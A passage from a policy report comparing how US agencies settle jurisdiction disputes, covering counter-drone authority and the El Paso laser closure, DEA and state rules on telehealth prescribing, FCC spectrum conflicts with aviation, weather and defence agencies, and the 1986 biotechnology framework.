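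Few officers have been able to use them. Anyone who wants to do more than track a drone or warn its operator must take a course, normally two weeks long, at an FBI center in Alabama. The center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department's *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) attributed the low number to delays in starting the training. Because large public events were approaching, it told prosecutors not to charge untrained officers for detecting or tracking drones before 1 December 2026. The policy does not cover jamming drones or shooting them down.

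Police who jam drones also need permission from the FCC, which had already clashed with the FAA over 5G. The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) granted this permission nationwide on 2 July, but only for 180 days, until late December. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, wants the FCC to add safeguards for phone networks and reconsider its legal reasoning.

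Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) sets out the argument. A separate law forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio signals, and the SAFER SKIES Act does not exempt police from it. FCC staff concluded that police share the federal government's immunity when they act under the federal program. CTIA replies that this immunity covers only the federal government's agents, and that local police act for themselves. If a court agreed with CTIA, police could lose the ability to jam drones, which Congress meant them to have.

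### The laser at El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026 the FAA ordered the airspace over El Paso, Texas, closed for ten days, but it lifted the order after about eight hours. The closure covered a radius of ten nautical miles up to 18,000 feet and stopped even medical evacuation flights, according to DroneXL (2026).

The Trump administration said that drones belonging to Mexican cartels had entered American airspace. Officials who spoke anonymously said that the military had a high-energy anti-drone laser at Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, and that the FAA was worried about the danger to passing planes. DW reported that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss it on 20 February. Before then, according to an Associated Press report in the Texas Tribune (2026), the Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, use the laser. One source in ABC News' *FAA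 shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) said that the object the laser shot down was a balloon.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the border agency may well have believed it was firing at a cartel drone. But an intruding drone does not explain the dispute between the agencies, which *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) reported based on several sources.

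According to those accounts, the dispute was over whether the military and the border agency could fire the laser before the FAA was satisfied that it was safe for air traffic, not over their power to destroy hostile drones. Homeland Security's statute requires it to "coordinate" with the FAA and provides that neither agency acquires the other's authority. It does not specify what happens if they coordinate and still disagree, or whether a planned meeting counts as coordination. The FAA could ground planes but had no power to stop the laser from being used.

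About two weeks later, the military used a laser to bring down a drone that turned out to belong to the border agency. The FAA responded by closing more airspace, around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, according to *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). By 8 March, the Pentagon and the FAA had agreed to test anti-drone lasers in New Mexico, according to *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026).

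The laser was in regular use by September. According to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, military officials said that it had destroyed 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone flights near the border had fallen by three quarters. Two weeks is a short time to judge a trend.

On 16 October the Transportation Department, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, this time acting together, announced a temporary ban on unauthorized drones along the U.S.-Mexico border (Lopez, 2026, *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border*). The ban extends 1.15 miles north of the border and up to 400 feet above the ground (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*).

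All of these agencies already answered to the president, who could have ordered them to agree before anyone fired the laser. But the White House can settle a dispute only after someone there notices it, and in this case it may have taken an airport closure for anyone there to notice.

### Why the safety question closed first

| Question | First clash | Interim settlement | Durable settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
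| Can the FAA regulate small drones? | March 2014 | November 2014 | December 2017 |
| Can cities and states restrict low flights? | December 2015 | September 2017, in Newton only | None |
| Can state and local police disable drones? | August 2020 | December 2025 | December 2025, expiring in 2031 |
| Can security agencies use lasers before the FAA is satisfied? | February 2026 | March 2026 | None |

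The first dispute dates from Geraghty's ruling because no public body had formally contested the FAA's power before then. An interim settlement took eight months, and a durable one took three years and nine months. Police waited five years and four months. The table has no row for privacy because no federal agency ever claimed it.

The FAA was the only agency that wanted to regulate drone safety. Its opponents were a pilot and a hobbyist, who could win in court but had no rival program for a congressional committee to protect. The old definition of an aircraft already covered drones, so Congress only had to undo its own exemption, which it could do in a defense bill that was almost certain to pass.

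The other questions require Congress to divide power between bodies with different aims. The FAA wants as little risk to planes as possible, while the border agency wants to stop a drone before it gets away. A law on low-altitude drone flights would have to say how far up a landowner's or a city's control extends, and any height Congress picked would take away something that either local governments or drone companies now claim.

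## Telehealth: the DEA, the health agencies and the state medical boards, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 Congress restricted the online prescribing of drugs that people may abuse and told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to create an exception for telehealth, which is medical care by video or telephone. By contrast, Congress has never said how the FAA and local governments should divide control of the air just above the ground. The DEA took 18 years to create the exception, and for almost seven of those years doctors relied on temporary permissions.

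### Who controls a prescription

Each state licenses the doctors who treat patients there, usually through a medical board made up mostly of doctors. The DEA, part of the Justice Department, controls drugs with a risk of abuse. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets federal health policy and runs Medicare, the public insurance program for people 65 and over and some people with disabilities.

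Controlled drugs fall into five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use. Schedule II includes Adderall and strong opioids. Buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, is in Schedule III, and Xanax and Ambien are in Schedule IV. A doctor needs a state license and a DEA registration to prescribe a controlled drug. The state license is enough to prescribe drugs that are not controlled, such as antibiotics.

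### An exception nobody could use

Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought the pills from an online pharmacy, and the doctor who prescribed them had never examined him. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug online. Before the Act, states had mostly decided what kind of examination a prescription required.

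After one in-person visit, a doctor can prescribe controlled medications to that patient remotely for as long as the treatment is legitimate, even for an unrelated problem, according to the DEA and HHS in their *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025). A doctor who once examined a patient's ankle could therefore prescribe Xanax by video ten years later, while a psychiatrist who had spoken to the same patient every month, but only by video, could not unless an exception applied.

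The act contains seven exceptions, one of which covers public health emergencies. Another lets the DEA and HHS jointly allow remote prescribing if they find that it is safe and guards against the diversion of medical drugs into illegal use. The exception meant for ordinary times was a special registration, which would let a doctor prescribe controlled drugs to patients without meeting them in person. Only the DEA could issue it, and the DEA wrote no rules for it. In October 2018, in a law on the opioid epidemic, Congress gave the agency one year to write them, a deadline it missed by seven years.

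Nobody disputed the DEA's jurisdiction over the registration, so no other agency was in a position to take over the job. The DEA also had little to gain from finishing it. People would blame the agency if a registered doctor sold prescriptions to addicts, but few would blame it for patients who never got an appointment.

### Four extensions

In March 2020, after HHS declared a public health emergency over COVID-19, the DEA used the emergency exception. In two letters to registered doctors, it let them prescribe Schedule II to V drugs by video, and buprenorphine by telephone, without first seeing the patient in person.

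The emergency was due to end in May 2023. That March, the DEA and HHS proposed permanent rules that would have restored much of the old requirement. A doctor could have prescribed a 30-day supply of most Schedule III to V drugs by video, but the patient would have needed an in-person visit to get more. Schedule II drugs would have required a visit first. The agencies received 38,369 comments in a month. Many objected that requiring a visit would cut off patients who had trouble reaching a doctor, according to McDermott's *DEA extends telemedicine flexibilities controlled substance prescribing for 2026*. The agencies instead extended the waiver, then extended it three more times.

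| Permission issued | Lasted until | Progress on a permanent rule |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | May 2023 | Overdue since October 2019 |
| May 2023 | November 2023, or a year longer for existing patients | Proposed in March 2023 |
| October 2023 | December 2024 | DEA had just held two days of public hearings |
| November 2024 | December 2025 | DEA had expected to finish that fall |
| December 2025 | December 2026 | New version proposed in January 2025 |

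The new version came out in the last week of the Biden administration. American Hospital Association (2025) describes three types of special registration, plus a separate registration for every state where a doctor had patients. One type was for platforms, the telehealth companies that connect patients with doctors. For Schedule II drugs, the doctor and patient would have had to be in the same state, and telehealth could have accounted for no more than half of a doctor's prescriptions.

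By the fourth extension, the best argument for the waiver was how many people used it. The DEA and HHS cited an unpublished estimate that doctors at 258 health care organizations wrote about 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2024, and that more than 7 million of these, or 16%, went to patients the prescriber had never examined in person. The agencies warned of a "telemedicine cliff" if the waiver ended. They also skipped the usual public comment period, saying that the deadline they had set was too close.

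In January 2025 the agencies issued two narrow permanent rules, one on buprenorphine and one on patients of the veterans' health system. Both took effect on December 31, 2025, after two delays. The waiver weakened even these rules, because doctors could ignore them and prescribe under the waiver, which had fewer requirements.

### Medicare's temporary rules

Medicare's telehealth rules also went through repeated temporary extensions, but Congress issued them. Before the pandemic, Medicare could generally pay for a telehealth visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and went to a clinic to make the call. HHS lifted those limits in 2020, and Congress has kept them lifted, mostly through spending bills, much as it extended the power to bring down drones.

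Medicare's telehealth permission lapsed for 41 days from 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. The DEA and HHS cited an analysis of medical records by Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues, which found that telehealth visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24% in the first 17 days. In several states, including Florida and New York, they fell by about 40% or more. The analysis did not measure patients' health, and some patients may have seen a doctor in person or waited. Still, visits would not have fallen that much if nobody had relied on the permission. Congress restored it that November and later extended it to the end of 2027.

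A temporary permission gets harder to end the longer it lasts, because each extension adds patients who would lose care. The permission also lets lawmakers and agencies put off the argument over what the permanent rule should be. Meanwhile, clinics have to decide whether to hire staff and buy equipment for a service that within months might be illegal or no longer reimbursed.

### Done Global

Some companies misused the waiver. Done Global, a San Francisco start-up, sold online subscriptions to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which doctors often prescribe Adderall. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs illegally and to commit health care fraud. Prosecutors said Done had arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and taken in over $100 million.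 They said it told prescribers to give stimulants to people who did not qualify, kept first appointments under 30 minutes, and discouraged follow-up by refusing to pay for it.

The waiver made this business possible on such a scale, because Adderall is a Schedule II drug and every new patient would otherwise have needed an in-person visit. Prescriptions still had to serve a legitimate medical purpose, so the waiver did not make the business legal. An in-person rule might not have stopped a determined company, since the Florida "pill mills" of the 2000s saw their customers in person and sold opioid prescriptions to anyone who could pay.

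The people who gained from the waiver are harder to count. Sid Khurana, a Las Vegas psychiatrist, said in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) that a patient in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours to keep getting care. The 7 million prescriptions went to patients like that as well as to patients like Done's, and the estimate does not separate them. Done's abuses came from how one company paid and instructed its prescribers, which is a better argument for supervising such companies than for making every patient travel to an appointment.

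### The special registration arrives

The DEA published *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) on 2 December 2026. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the fourth extension ends.

The DEA's final rule creates two registrations. One lets qualified practitioners prescribe drugs in Schedules III to V to patients they have never examined in person. The other also covers Schedule II drugs but is limited to seven specialties, including psychiatry, pediatrics and cancer care. Doctors also need a DEA registration, which costs $55 and lasts three years, for each state where they have telehealth patients (Kuntz, 2026, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*). State law still applies, so nurse practitioners in stricter states may be unable to use the registration fully.

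After reading 6,475 comments, the DEA dropped the 50% cap, the same-state requirement and the registration of platforms. It also dropped the nationwide check of prescription records, because states keep those records in separate databases and the agency concluded that searching all of them would not be feasible. Doctors must instead check the records of the patient's state, their own state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where they have reason to think the patient might fill the prescription.

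Without the platform registration, the DEA registers the doctor who writes a prescription and the pharmacy that fills it, but not the company that recruits the patient, schedules the appointment and pays the doctor. Prosecutors can still charge such a company, but only after it has done harm. Executives of the telehealth company Done were arrested in June 2024, about four years after the waiver began.

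The permanent rule begins with another temporary permission. The DEA does not expect to open applications until June 2027, so doctors can keep prescribing without the registration until 15 August. Those who apply by that date can keep prescribing by video until they get an answer. Pharmacies do not have to start reporting data on these prescriptions until 2028, and doctors do not have to until 2032.

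The DEA (2026) said it wanted to balance access against diversion and to end the reliance on "recurring temporary extensions". HHS made fewer separate statements, but it signed all four extensions, which emphasized avoiding interruptions in care. It had to sign them because they used an exception that it controls jointly with the DEA. The law requires the DEA only to consult HHS on the special registration. Compared with the extensions, the new system therefore shifts some control over remote prescribing from HHS to the DEA.

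The American Medical Association welcomed the rule in *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*. Telehealth lobbyists were less happy and said that some provisions could reduce access (Vaidya, 2026, *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*).

### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

Most prescriptions are for drugs the DEA does not control, and the state boards set the rules for those. Their longest fight over telehealth was in Texas, with Teladoc. Employers paid the company to let their workers consult a doctor by telephone. A call typically cost $40, while an office visit averaged $145. Teladoc said its doctors did not prescribe controlled drugs.

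A Texas rule from 2003 required doctors to reach a diagnosis through accepted practices "such as" taking a history and doing a physical examination. In June 2011 the Texas Medical Board wrote to Teladoc that the rule always required a face-to-face examination. Teladoc sued, and the next month a state judge blocked the board from enforcing its interpretation. An appeals court ruled in December 2014 that the board had in effect rewritten its rule without following the required procedure. In January 2015 the board issued an emergency rule that explicitly required a face-to-face visit. A state judge found no emergency and blocked that rule, and in April the board adopted the requirement through the normal procedure.

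By then a Supreme Court ruling had given Teladoc a new legal argument. States are generally immune from federal antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade, and most lawyers assumed that state licensing boards were too. In February 2015 the Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The justices held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. *Teladoc Antitrust Litigation Reaches the End of the Road* (Semko, 2017) describes the wave of lawsuits against state boards that followed. Teladoc filed one in April, arguing that Texas doctors were using the state's medical board to keep out a cheaper competitor.

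On 29 May 2015, in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board*, Judge Robert Pitman of the federal district court in Austin suspended the new rule five days before it was due to take effect. He found that it would probably raise prices and reduce access to care. The board's only justification was that examinations improve quality, and its evidence was mostly anecdotes about misdiagnoses. The board also cited a study of Teladoc's patients in California, but one of the researchers, Ateev Mehrotra, testified that it had presented hypotheses from the study's introduction as findings. For the most common conditions in his data, 6% of Teladoc calls led to follow-up care, compared with 13% of office visits and 20% of emergency room visits.

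Those figures do not prove that telephone care is as good, because people with milder symptoms may be more likely to call. But the board had to justify restricting competition, and it had no comparable data. The ruling was preliminary and unusually narrow. At that stage the board had chosen not to claim immunity or to dispute that its members had acted together.

The board later claimed immunity, but in December 2015, in *Teladoc, Inc. et al v. Texas Medical Board, et al*, Pitman rejected the claim, holding that Texas did not actively supervise the board. State courts could strike down a rule that exceeded the board's legal powers but could not judge whether it was good policy, and legislative committees could comment on a proposed rule but not veto it. The board appealed, the FTC and the Justice Department sided with Teladoc, and the board dropped the appeal in October 2016, as King & Spalding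 reported. Morgan Lewis (2017) adds that the board had agreed that year to promote a new state law.

The governor signed the bill on 27 May 2017. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017), the law took away the board's power to require a face-to-face consultation before a telehealth visit. It also barred agencies from holding telehealth to a higher standard than in-person care. McDermott's *Texas Takes the Final Steps to Embrace Telemedicine* connects this limit with the long fight. The board rewrote its rules, and Teladoc dropped the case in November.

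No court decided whether the Texas rule had broken antitrust law. The lawsuit made the board's position too difficult to maintain, and the legislature then settled the dispute by statute. Antitrust law would have been much less useful against a state that closely supervised its board, or whose legislature had itself required in-person visits.

### Licenses by compact

Even after the Texas law, a doctor in Oklahoma needed a Texas license to treat a Texan by telephone. Congress could have tried to create a national license, but most states preferred to issue their own licenses faster. They joined the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, a contract that each member state's legislature enacts as law, which makes it much harder to leave than an MOU.

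Under the compact, a doctor applies through the board of a home state, which checks the doctor's qualifications and issues a letter confirming them. Other member states, rather than the compact itself, then use the letter to issue their own full licenses. A doctor legally practices medicine where the patient is, so the patient's state keeps its power to discipline the doctor (CompHealth, 2026). No board had to give up jurisdiction, which probably explains why so many states agreed.

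In 2024 the compact accounted for 37% of new licenses in its member jurisdictions, according to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *FY2025 Annual Report* (2025). About half of the doctors who used it waited a week or less for all the licenses they requested. North Carolina began issuing licenses through the compact in January 2026, and nearly 1,400 doctors applied in the first five months (North Carolina Medical Board's *IMLC's impact on NC* (2026)). By late October, 44 states, the District of Columbia and Guam had joined. California and New York were not on the membership list published in April 2025 (Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission, 2025) and have still not joined.

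The compact helps less once a doctor has the licenses. A doctor with patients in ten states still pays ten boards and follows ten sets of telehealth rules. Under the DEA's new rule, the same doctor may also need up to ten telehealth registrations to prescribe controlled drugs. The states could agree on how to check a doctor's credentials because they were already checking much the same things. They disagree more about what a doctor may do by video, and the compact leaves that to each state.

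### Dating the two disputes

The best starting point for the federal dispute is the Ryan Haight Act of October 2008, which gave the DEA a say over examinations that state boards had regulated. There was no obvious first clash, since neither the DEA nor HHS formally denied the other's power. The interim settlement was the waiver of March 2020, 11 years and five months after the Act. The special registration will take effect more than 18 years after the Act, but it does not yet count as a durable settlement, because Congress required a registration without specifying most of its terms and a new administration could rewrite the rule.

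The Texas dispute began in July 2011, when a state judge first blocked the board's interpretation. The board kept trying to impose the requirement until the federal injunction of May 2015, so that injunction was the interim settlement, reached after three years and ten months. The durable settlement came two years later, with the statute of May 2017.

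## Radio spectrum: the FCC and the aviation, weather and defence agencies

The DEA was slow to allow remote prescribing partly because people would blame it for drug abuse but not for missed appointments. With radio spectrum, different agencies are held responsible for the benefits and the harms. The FCC gets the credit when a new wireless service starts, but another agency gets the blame if the service disturbs a plane's instruments, a weather satellite or a military GPS receiver.

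### One spectrum, two managers

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies, measured in gigahertz (GHz) and divided into bands. The FCC decides who outside the federal government may use each band, usually by auctioning licenses. NTIA, the Commerce Department office that brokered the drone privacy guidelines, manages the federal government's own use. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2021) explains that NTIA also chairs a committee of 19 federal agencies and sends the FCC their comments on its plans.

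A transmitter can disturb a receiver in the next band in two ways. Some of its power may leak into that band, and the FCC limits such leakage. Or its signal may stay within its own band but be so close and strong that a receiver with a weak filter still picks it up. Engineers can fix the second problem by turning down the transmitter or improving the receiver, so the two industries argue over who should pay.

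### 5G and the altimeters

A radio altimeter measures a plane's height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Pilots depend on it when they land in fog, and so do automatic landing and collision-warning systems. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) warns that a false reading just before landing could make a plane maneuver dangerously, too late for the pilot to correct it. Altimeters use the band from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. For decades, satellites used the frequencies just below. Their signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so manufacturers had little reason to fit altimeters with strong filters.

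In February 2020 the FCC decided to move the satellites out of the lower C-band (3.7 to 3.98 GHz) and auction those frequencies for 5G. That left a gap of 0.22 GHz below the frequencies the altimeters use. The FCC concluded that well-designed altimeters should not normally have trouble. In May aviation groups petitioned it to limit the new transmitters, but it did not rule for six years. On 1 December the FAA and the Transportation Department asked NTIA to get the auction postponed, but NTIA did not pass their letter to the FCC. Bidding opened a week later and raised about $81 billion, more than half of it from Verizon.

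AT&T and Verizon planned to switch on the new frequencies on 5 December 2021. On 2 November the FAA published a bulletin warning that altimeters might malfunction, and two days later the carriers postponed the launch by a month. On 7 December the FAA issued orders that would stop planes from landing in poor visibility wherever it judged 5G to be a danger. The FAA could restrict the planes but had no power over the transmitters, just as it later had none over the laser at El Paso.

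On 31 December Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg and the head of the FAA asked the carriers to delay the launch by up to two more weeks. The carriers refused on 2 January 2022 but agreed the next day. On 17 January airline executives warned that the FAA's restrictions could disrupt more than 1,100 flights and 100,000 passengers in one day. On 18 January, hours before the new launch date, AT&T and Verizon agreed to leave some transmitters near airports switched off.

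The FAA used the time to test altimeters and cleared most of the airline fleet. That June, the wireless carriers agreed to keep limits around airports until July 2023 while airlines fitted filters or bought new altimeters. In March 2023, the wireless carriers promised the FCC to keep some limits until January 2028.

Companies negotiating under a deadline settled the dispute without a court ruling, a new statute or a change to the FCC's rules. Government officials pressed the carriers hard but never ordered them to wait.

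The airlines paid for the refits, which their international trade association put at more than $638 million. The wireless carriers had to wait to make full use of licenses they had already bought. The FCC made the auction winners cover the satellite companies' moving costs and offered those companies up to $9.7 billion more for moving early. Its policy was to compensate users it moved out of a band, which excluded the airlines because their altimeters were staying in the same band.

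AT&T complained that nearly 40 other countries had introduced 5G in these frequencies without disrupting aviation. The FAA replied that some of those countries used less power or kept transmitters away from runways. No known crash has resulted from 5G in the United States, but because the carriers limited 5G near airports, the absence of crashes does not show whether the original plan was safe.

The FAA had reason to be cautious either way, because a crash would be a disaster for the agency, while a delay to faster phones would do it almost no harm. The FCC has nearly the opposite incentive. Auction money goes to the Treasury, but Congress and the wireless industry judge the FCC largely by how much spectrum it releases. The law also requires it to prevent harmful interference, though it decides how much interference counts as harmful.

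### Weather satellites at 24 GHz

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, was in a weaker position than the FAA. Its satellites measure water vapor by detecting its faint natural emissions just below 24 GHz. The physical properties of water vapor determine that frequency, so the satellites cannot move to another band. Interference can also go unnoticed, because a corrupted measurement may still look plausible.

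In October 2014 the FCC asked for comments on allowing mobile service at 24 GHz. GAO found that NASA, which uses weather satellite measurements, first commented on the band in November 2017, when it asked the FCC to commit to protecting the satellites. NOAA did not comment until June 2018, after the FCC had opened the band to mobile service. The FCC later cited the two agencies' silence as a reason to keep its limit on signals leaking out of the band. The agencies had assumed that the FCC would wait for a 2019 conference at which governments would set international limits.

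NOAA's studies for that conference supported a much stricter limit than the FCC's. The FCC disputed the studies' assumptions about how companies would deploy 5G and asked to see intermediate results, which NOAA's commercial software could not produce. NASA therefore redid the analysis with its own software. The FCC received the new study in March 2019, the month it began auctioning the band, and objected to it as well.

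The agencies had no procedure for breaking a deadlock, so the FCC asked the White House for support. The United States then entered the negotiations with the FCC's limit, but without a supporting study that the US agencies had agreed on. Some officials told GAO they did not know who had made that decision.

In November 2019 the conference chose a compromise that cut the permitted leakage from 5G base stations to about a twentieth of what the FCC allowed, and to about an eightieth from September 2027. The FCC put these limits into its own rules in late 2024. Foreign governments had in effect settled an argument between American agencies, after carriers had bought their licenses. "The United States' spectrum management process failed our nation's forecasters," Eddie Bernice Johnson, chair of the House Science Committee, said at a 2021 hearing, according to SpaceNews.

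NOAA's late comments were partly to blame, but the FAA had also raised its concerns before an auction and failed to stop it. The FAA had leverage afterward because it could keep planes from landing, while NOAA had no comparable power.

### Ligado

Ligado, a satellite company, wanted to build a mobile network on the ground using frequencies close to those of GPS, which the military runs. An earlier version, proposed when the company was called LightSquared, failed in 2012 after tests showed interference with GPS receivers. The Pentagon led the opposition to the revised plan, and in December 2019 NTIA told the FCC that the executive branch could not recommend it.

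The FCC unanimously approved the plan in April 2020, but required Ligado to use far less power than it had first proposed and to repair or replace any government receivers it harmed. The Pentagon and the FCC disagreed about what counted as harm. The Pentagon's threshold was a drop of one decibel, or about a fifth, in a GPS receiver's signal-to-noise ratio. The FCC wanted evidence that the receiver performed worse.

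The FCC had the legal power to issue the license, but its decision did not end the dispute. NTIA asked it to reconsider. In January 2021 Congress restricted the Pentagon from doing business with companies that operated such a network and ordered an independent study. The National Academies reported in 2022 that the network would not disrupt most ordinary GPS receivers but would disrupt some high-precision receivers and some satellite phones used by the military. Ligado then put off its first launch.

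In October 2023 Ligado sued the government for $39 billion, alleging that the Pentagon had in effect taken its spectrum, partly by using it for military systems. A judge let most of the case go ahead in November 2024. Ligado filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, almost five years after it got permission for the network, which it still had not built. It planned to let another company use its frequencies for satellite service.

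### The memorandum of 2022

In all three disputes, the FCC and NTIA worked under a January 2003 memorandum of understanding. It called for them to settle differences by consensus "whenever possible" but included no procedure for when that failed. Officials at both agencies told GAO they had not needed such a procedure because routine coordination worked well. GAO recommended one anyway because the trouble arose in hard cases.

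The FCC and NTIA signed a new *Memorandum of Understanding* in August 2022. Under it, their heads meet at least quarterly and their staffs at least monthly. Each agency tries to give the other at least 20 business days' notice before a final action that might cause interference. For the FCC, this explicitly includes actions that might affect federal users in neighboring bands. Both agencies should back their objections with technical data. If their senior engineers cannot agree, the dispute can go to the agency heads.

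The procedure has no further steps. Like the old agreement, the new one says that neither the FCC nor NTIA needs the other's approval to act. The FAA, NOAA and the Pentagon did not sign it and still depend on NTIA to speak for them. Had this agreement been in place in 2020, the FCC could still have approved Ligado. The FAA's letter might have reached the FCC sooner, but only if NTIA had chosen to support it.

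In November 2023 the White House added a council of agency heads with its own process for escalating disputes. GAO now counts its recommendations on the memorandum and on resolving disputes as carried out. But the FCC has not completed another GAO recommendation, to agree with other agencies on how to design interference studies for international conferences. The lack of such an agreement had stalled the 24 GHz studies.

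### The upper C-band

In July 2025 Congress restored the FCC's power to hold auctions, which had lapsed in 2023, and ordered the agency to auction at least 100 megahertz between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz within two years. The FCC chose to offer 160 megahertz. This will leave only 60 megahertz between 5G and the altimeters, so the technical problem is harder than in 2020.

This time the FAA proposed a standard for new altimeters in January 2026, six months before the FCC decided. The agencies released matching final rules on 24 July. US airlines must upgrade their altimeters by 30 December 2030, and most other owners of planes with altimeters have until 31 October 2034. According to the FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), binding limits on power, leakage and antenna height will apply to both parts of the C-band from the airlines' deadline. The carriers have offered to extend their voluntary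 limits until then.

The other big change is that the winning bidders will fund rebates for the new altimeters, which the FCC expects to cost $3.83 billion to $5.71 billion. The FCC acknowledged that it had never used its compensation policy for a neighboring band and that the rebates did not strictly fit the policy. It relied instead on its general power to attach conditions to licenses, which a bidder could still challenge in court. Airlines had asked for their actual costs but will get fixed amounts, and foreign operators will get nothing, according to AVweb's *FAA Sets Radio Altimeter Upgrade Deadlines*. The FAA (2026) expects commercial planes to have the new equipment several years earlier than would otherwise have been feasible.

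The industries still disagreed. In the spring CTIA, the wireless trade group, complained that the FAA's technical assumptions could restrict 5G "without any real world safety benefit", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FAA Rules could Hinder Upper C-band Use, Mobile Industry Fears*. But in 2021 the carriers had already paid for their spectrum, whereas this time the industries were arguing before the auction, which starts on 27 April 2027 (Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*). A company that expects restrictions or a large bill for rebates can therefore bid less.

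It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the 2022 memorandum, because the agencies also had a deadline from Congress and a recent fiasco to learn from. The White House also reviewed the FCC's order under the 2025 executive order on independent agencies, a check that did not exist in 2020. The rebates probably mattered a great deal, because they gave aviation a reason to accept the plan. The plan is still untested in practice. The aviation industry does not expect to publish its standard for the new altimeters until early 2027, and no carrier can use the new frequencies before the end of 2030.

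### Dating the disputes

No agency denied that the FCC could issue these licenses, so the best starting point for each dispute is another agency's first formal warning or objection to the FCC's plan. The FAA's letter of December 2020 does not count because it never reached the FCC.

| Dispute | First objection | Interim settlement | Durable settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G and altimeters | November 2021 | January 2022 | March 2023, expiring in 2028 |
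| Weather satellites at 24 GHz | November 2017 | Late 2024 | Late 2024 |
| Ligado and GPS | December 2019 | None | None |

The altimeter dispute reached an interim settlement in 11 weeks. The carriers' promises were meant to be temporary, but they count as durable because they outlasted the change of president in 2025. The rules of July 2026 would replace them, but a later administration could still change how altimeters are protected, because Congress ordered only the auction and left that protection to the two agencies.

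## Genetic engineering: the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture

In June 1986, before any farmer had planted an engineered crop for sale, the White House published a plan that divided the regulation of genetic engineering among the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture. It did not ask Congress for a new law, and the agencies still follow the plan. By contrast, the White House did not create a council to which agencies could escalate spectrum disputes until 2023, after the worst of those disputes had already happened.

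Genetic engineering means altering an organism's DNA directly, for example by inserting a gene from another species. Scientists developed the method in 1973. It can produce medicines, crops, animals and pesticides, and each already had its own laws.

### The frost experiment

Federal oversight began with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Its 1976 guidelines banned releasing engineered organisms outdoors, though from 1978 its director could make exceptions. The guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH money, so they did not bind most private companies.

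In June 1983 the director let two University of California scientists spray altered bacteria on plots of potatoes, tomatoes and beans. The natural bacteria live on leaves and help ice form. The scientists had removed the gene responsible and hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones. *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (Pendorf, 1985) estimates frost damage to American crops at $1 billion to $3 billion a year.

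The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group critical of biotechnology, and several others sued that September. Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, and the plaintiffs argued that NIH had not done so. In May 1984 a judge halted the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release. On appeal, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the experiment on hold until NIH did a proper assessment, but lifted the ban on approving other releases.

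The judges ruled on how thoroughly NIH had to study a release. They had not been asked which agency should be in charge, but they cited a House subcommittee's finding that NIH's advisers had limited expertise and limited jurisdiction over environmental hazards.

Meanwhile, a private company wanted to test nearly the same bacteria. The EPA applied an old pesticide law to these new organisms because their purpose was to displace a pest, and it gave the company a permit in late 1985. The foundation sued again and lost in March 1986 (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

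### The 1986 framework

In the spring of 1984, with the first lawsuit pending, the Reagan administration formed a working group of the agencies involved. The White House science office published the group's proposal on 31 December.

The agencies' claims in the proposal overlapped. The EPA planned to regulate engineered microbes, whether or not they were pesticides. The Department of Agriculture claimed broad power over engineered plants and animals, and over microbes that infect them. Both agencies could have claimed a microbe designed to kill weeds by infecting them. Fogelman, a critic of the policy, quotes the department acknowledging that jurisdictions might overlap.

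President Reagan approved the final version in June 1986. The announcement predicted that biotechnology would become "a major industrial force" (Reagan Library, 1986). The plan, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), assigned products to agencies by their use. The FDA would review engineered drugs because it already reviewed drugs, and the EPA would review engineered pesticides. Where several agencies had power over one product, the framework named a lead agency and called for coordinated reviews, and the agencies agreed to let each other's scientists take part.

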